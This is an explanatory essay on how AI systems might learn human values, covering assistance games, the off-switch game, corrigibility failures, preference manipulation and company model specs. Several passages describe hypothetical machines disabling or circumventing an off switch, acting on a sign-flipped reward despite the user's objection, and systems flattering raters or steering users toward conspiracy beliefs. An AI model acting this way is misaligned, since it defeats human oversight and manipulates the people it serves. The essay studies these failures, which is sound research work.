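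Some critics object that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we do not demand this of relatives. If a daughter correctly reports what her father recently told her he wanted, few people would object that she doesn't know why he wanted it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, add that whether a machine can understand depends on what "understanding" means. If it requires a conscious experience of seeing how things fit together, language models probably lack it, but many theorists accept a sense that does not require consciousness. Earp and colleagues doubt that a useful predictor needs understanding in either sense. If a grandfather would not want treatment while in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery, knowing this helps even if nobody knows why.

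That is true as long as his situation resembles the one he had in mind. Suppose a new treatment gives him a 20 percent chance of full recovery and a very good chance of recovering everything except his sense of smell. Taken literally, his wish rules out the treatment. If he was afraid of no longer recognising his family, he would probably want it. His relatives can only work this out if they know or can guess the reason for his wish.

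A personalised predictor might help give reasons too. Earp and colleagues describe a system that cites a 1990 email from John to a friend whose father could not communicate after a stroke, in which John said he would never want to be kept alive like that. His relatives could read the email and decide how much weight to give it. This is much more useful than an explanation without a source, since a language model can write a plausible explanation for either decision.

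There is little evidence so far about how accurate such predictors would be. Earp and colleagues report that Starke and Jox helped to develop a similar system using somewhat different methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6 percent. This is close to the surrogates' 68 percent, but the figures come from different studies, and both are hard to interpret without a baseline.

Researchers can never fully check a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want, because some patients do not recover and those who do may have changed their minds. The best available test is to present hypothetical situations to people who can still decide for themselves and compare their choices with the predictions, although they might choose differently in a real situation.

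### Tests of understanding

The three philosophical accounts disagree about what understanding is, but they suggest many of the same tests. If a system understands why Emil buys flowers, it should be able to do the following, with its predictions on record before anyone sees what he does:

- Predict what he will do when his routine no longer serves its purpose, for example because the city has moved the grave.
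- Predict his choice between unfamiliar options, such as heather and tulips, when properties that used to occur together come apart.
- Predict how he would respond to new information, such as hearing that his sister has already put flowers on the grave.
- Use the same want to predict other kinds of behaviour, such as phoning his sister when he is ill.
- Distinguish him from a man who buys the same flowers every Friday for his wife.
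- Identify a reason that Emil recognises as his own, and predict what he will do if it no longer applies.

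## What does this mean for AI systems meant to learn human values?

In value learning, designers have an AI system learn what people value instead of giving it a fixed goal. A florist's software only has to predict what a customer will buy, but an AI agent that acts for the customer also has to decide what to do while it is still unsure what the customer wants.

Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that people can hardly ever state their goals completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would try to stop anyone from interfering. Russell, who helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning, proposes three principles instead:

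- The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
- At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

An *assistance game* expresses these principles mathematically. A person and a machine both score points according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. The person knows the machine is learning and can act to teach it. Nadia might order decaf at four and ordinary coffee the next morning just to show a new agent that the time of day matters to her.

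### Why uncertainty makes a machine ask

Suppose Nadia's agent finds a cheap, non-refundable ticket for a night train. She often travels by train and usually buys the cheapest fare, so the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that the ticket is worth +10 to her. But her record contains no night trains. If she can't sleep on them, the ticket is worth −10.

| What the agent does | If she can sleep on trains (60%) | If she can't (40%) | Average |
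|---|---|---|---|
| Books the ticket | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and books only if she agrees | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Asking is worth 4 more than booking straight away, because Nadia's answer prevents the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the general case. Let U be the value of an action to the person and π(U) the probability that the person allows it. Then

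benefit of asking = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the machine considers possible. If the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, the benefit is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the original game, the person has an off switch that the machine could disable. A machine that is uncertain in this way has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person will use it only to prevent something bad.

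People also make mistakes. Suppose Nadia has a chance e of giving the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. Asking is then worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 40 percent. An agent that was 95 percent sure she would like the ticket would ask only if it thought she was wrong less than 5 percent of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the agent asks only if it thinks Nadia is less likely to be wrong than it is.

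This is sometimes the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Questions also take up people's time. If the annoyance of each question counts as a loss of 1 for Nadia, an agent that is 95 percent sure should book without asking, since even a perfect answer would gain only 0.5. Designers could make an agent ask more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this also makes it less useful.

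### When the machine's model is wrong

The agent asks because of what it believes about Nadia, so a false belief can remove its reason to ask. If it thinks she gives the wrong answer 45 percent of the time, it estimates that asking is worth only 1.5 and books the ticket without asking. If she is actually wrong 5 percent of the time, asking would have been worth 5.5.

A mistake in the reward function is worse. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the agent counts a sleepless night as +10. Nadia says no, and the agent correctly infers that she can't sleep on trains. It still books the ticket, because its reward function assigns +10 to the trip whether or not she can sleep.

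*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which such an error outweighs all the benefits. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth 2 half the time and −50 otherwise. The person knows which value the risky action has and advises the machine. In 10 percent of games, a sign error makes the machine value the bad outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person advises. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game, while the other 95 percent can add at most 1.9.

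An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because it calculates that stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2. If the designers instead make it obey every order to stop, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can get around the switch beforehand, it will.

One reply is that the machine should also be uncertain about its own reward function and its model of the person. Carey answers that no machine can reason about every possible set of values, so designers have to use approximations, which can also contain errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also implies that observing more behaviour can't by itself correct a wrong assumption about how a person plans.

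Assistance games are also hard to solve. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), calculating the best strategies still takes too long to do while helping someone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games. AssistanceZero helped effectively in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But a goal in Minecraft is much easier to specify than what someone wants from a career or a friendship.

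A correct inference also doesn't give an agent permission to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes a mandate from an inferred preference. Nadia may want the ticket and still object to software spending her money without asking.

### Are preferences too thin a target?

Russell's first principle makes satisfying human preferences the machine's goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that a preference only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the person's values and reasons behind the ranking, and a system needs these to apply the preference to new options as the person would wish.

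One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate values, weighs those values against each other, and then chooses. Suppose Nadia goes to a friend's first concert instead of having an early night. The concert is better for loyalty and the early night is better for health, and tonight she gives loyalty more weight. A system that records only "concert over early night" might suggest another late concert next week, whereas one that models the three stages could predict that she will stay at home unless a friend is playing.

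Sometimes people can't complete the second stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without considering them equal. If they were equal, adding 100 euros a year to one would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

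*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this objection to assistance games, in which the machine is uncertain which utility function a person has but is designed on the assumption that the person has one. If the would-be emigrant has no ranking of the options, more questions will not reveal one, and the machine may treat one day's answer as a settled preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its role. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending one option is best, lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. If a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its norms. People who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree that self-driving cars should obey traffic rules.

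They argue that developers already do something similar. Developers usually ask raters which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless. The raters' choices are therefore judgements about how well an answer meets a standard, and a reward model trained on them learns an approximation of that standard rather than what any of the raters wants in life.

### The reply from defenders of preferences

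Defenders can answer that preferences, taken broadly, already include all of this. If Nadia cares about loyalty, her all-things-considered ranking will reflect it. Russell wants machines to respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are", without deciding in advance what should matter to people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a utility function covering whole histories can even give weight to keeping a promise, but argue that such flexible functions can fit almost any record of behaviour, so a system would have trouble finding the right one.

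Another defence is that satisfying people's preferences generally makes them better off. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) sets out this argument and the usual objections, that preferences can rest on false beliefs or adapt to poor circumstances. Nadia's order of green tea is an example of a preference that rests on a false belief.

Whether an assistant follows norms or preferences also affects who decides. If it follows a norm that people should get enough sleep, it may discourage Nadia from going to the concert, whereas a system that aims at her preferences leaves the decision to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant would respect her choice too, but somebody has to write the norms that require this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to take part in writing them. Li warns that the results may then depend on how well a community can organise such discussions,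 which could increase existing inequalities.

The two sides partly agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They also accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, which they treat as evidence of the user's values. The disagreement matters most when someone's preferences conflict, change or don't cover the choice at hand. A broad definition of preference doesn't help in those cases, because it doesn't supply a ranking that the person lacks.

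### Richer models of value

Li reports that Edelman and colleagues proposed "thick" models of value in 2025, in which a value comes with a justification. A thin model might record that Nadia values watching short videos. A thick one would also need to record why watching them is worthwhile, so it could exclude an attachment that comes only from addiction or manipulation. But someone still has to judge whether a justification is good enough.

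Li also describes a distinction that Khamassi and colleagues made in 2024 between weak and strong alignment. A weakly aligned system reproduces the statistical patterns in what people say about values. Strong alignment requires a system to understand values, work out people's intentions and predict the effects of actions. Khamassi and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could identify principles such as human dignity in standard questions but failed in ambiguous situations that required reasoning about causes and intentions. These were the 2024 versions, and today's chatbots are much more capable.

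Testing for values is difficult. In 2025, Khan and colleagues examined surveys used to measure how closely language models match the values of different cultures. Li reports that they found the apparent match sometimes came from the survey's design.

### Systems that change what people want

All of these approaches become harder to apply if the system changes the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. An assistant that learned to maximise her eventual satisfaction might have spent the meantime soothing her worries about her health. Alice would end up content, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

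In a second example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he came to believe them. His reaction to the first one the system shows him counts as −100, and his reaction to each later one as +100. If the system adds up these reactions over three or more rounds, its best strategy is to turn him into a believer. Carroll and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person's preferences whenever the new ones are easier to satisfy.

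In a third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but hasn't pursued it. His assistant could persuade him to become one, but he would hate being a poet.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | Where this fails |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
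| Those the person has at the end | It gains even from a single round of influence |
| Those the person has at the start | Bob can't change his mind, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone to develop better ones, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Those at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | In most of the examples, it can only do nothing |
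| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait pays off at once, and the system can't plan |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and acting on it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| Every set the person could have, each of which must favour using the system over not using it | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A recommender that maximises clicks over time resembles the first row. Ordinary chatbot training is closer to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get a higher score by flattering or misleading them.

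These simple examples show that each answer can fail, but not how often it would. However, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows all of the person's possible preferences, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Bob could be a pupil who dislikes mathematics, and the system a tutor who gets him to enjoy it. The pupil may have come to see what is interesting about a proof, whereas the Bob in the earlier example may believe a false story because he has seen it fifty times. A system that represents both changes only as new rewards can't tell them apart. A model that includes people's reasons could at least represent the difference, although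 philosophers still disagree about which changes are legitimate.

### What people would want if they knew more

One way to pick the correct set of preferences is idealised extrapolation. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Under his proposal, the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

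An AI system meant to learn human values would need a model of people's reasons. Nadia and the man behind her in the queue have identical past orders, but if they knew about the caffeine, she would switch to peppermint tea and he would not. A system could not predict this difference from their orders alone.

The system could study how other customers' orders changed after they read about caffeine. This might give the right average change. But some of those customers wanted to sleep and others wanted to stay awake, and the system would still have to find out which Nadia wants.

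Predicting what a person would decide after reflection takes even more detail about their motives. Suppose Emil finds letters showing that his mother never felt neglected. He may decide to visit her grave less often if he has been going out of guilt, but the letters give him no reason to stop if he goes out of love.

One objection is that extrapolation may not have a single result. Someone who reads about factory farming and then spends a year with shepherds may end up with different views from someone who does the same things in the opposite order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes, such as taking up a new way of life, don't leave a person better informed or more rational. More knowledge would not determine whether to prefer the old life or the new one. They also doubt that anyone knows how to put coherent extrapolated volition into practice.

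It is also unclear why Nadia should defer to an imaginary, better-informed version of herself, who might love bitter tea that Nadia can't stand. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that we should ask what the informed self would want for the actual one. An informed Nadia who loved bitter tea would presumably not order it for the Nadia who hates it. This answer works well for tea, but less well when the two Nadias disagree about what makes a life worthwhile.

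Finally, people's extrapolated wishes may not agree. If they conflict on most important questions, the AI would have little to act on. And as with any idealised forecast, nobody could check a system's prediction that everyone would agree with it after enough thought.

### What companies ask of their models

AI companies have not adopted any of these proposals in full, but their published guidance now relies more on explaining reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules for its Claude models, and it explains the rules it does contain. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough that it could usually work out the rules itself. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways".

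Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the constitution includes hard constraints, which are absolute rules such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution in training to generate examples and rank Claude's responses.

In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part explains how models should use earlier conversations and memories when judging what someone wants.

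An instruction is usually better evidence than a click, because people give it deliberately and can explain its purpose. But it can also rest on a false belief. If Nadia asks an agent to order green tea for this evening, and the agent remembers that she sleeps badly, the order alone is a poor guide to what she wants, because she may not know that green tea contains caffeine. The agent could mention the caffeine and let her decide. This would also fit the Spec's value of helping people understand and make their own choices.

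Both documents set out what the companies want, but they are not evidence of what the models have learned. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The reasons in Anthropic's constitution are also mostly reasons for Claude to behave in certain ways, so a model could understand all of them and still misjudge why Nadia wants tea.

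When trainers rank responses by how well they fit a document, a model may learn the reasons in it or only the kind of answer that ranks highly. It may also state a reason without applying it, like the small model that identified what characters believed but couldn't predict what they would do. Easy examples don't help distinguish these possibilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

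A better test would use a case where following a rule doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose developers teach a model to advise people with chest pain to see a doctor, and explain that these people may need an examination. A cardiologist then describes a patient she has just examined and asks about the results. If the model still advises seeing a doctor, it has learned the rule but not the reason for it.
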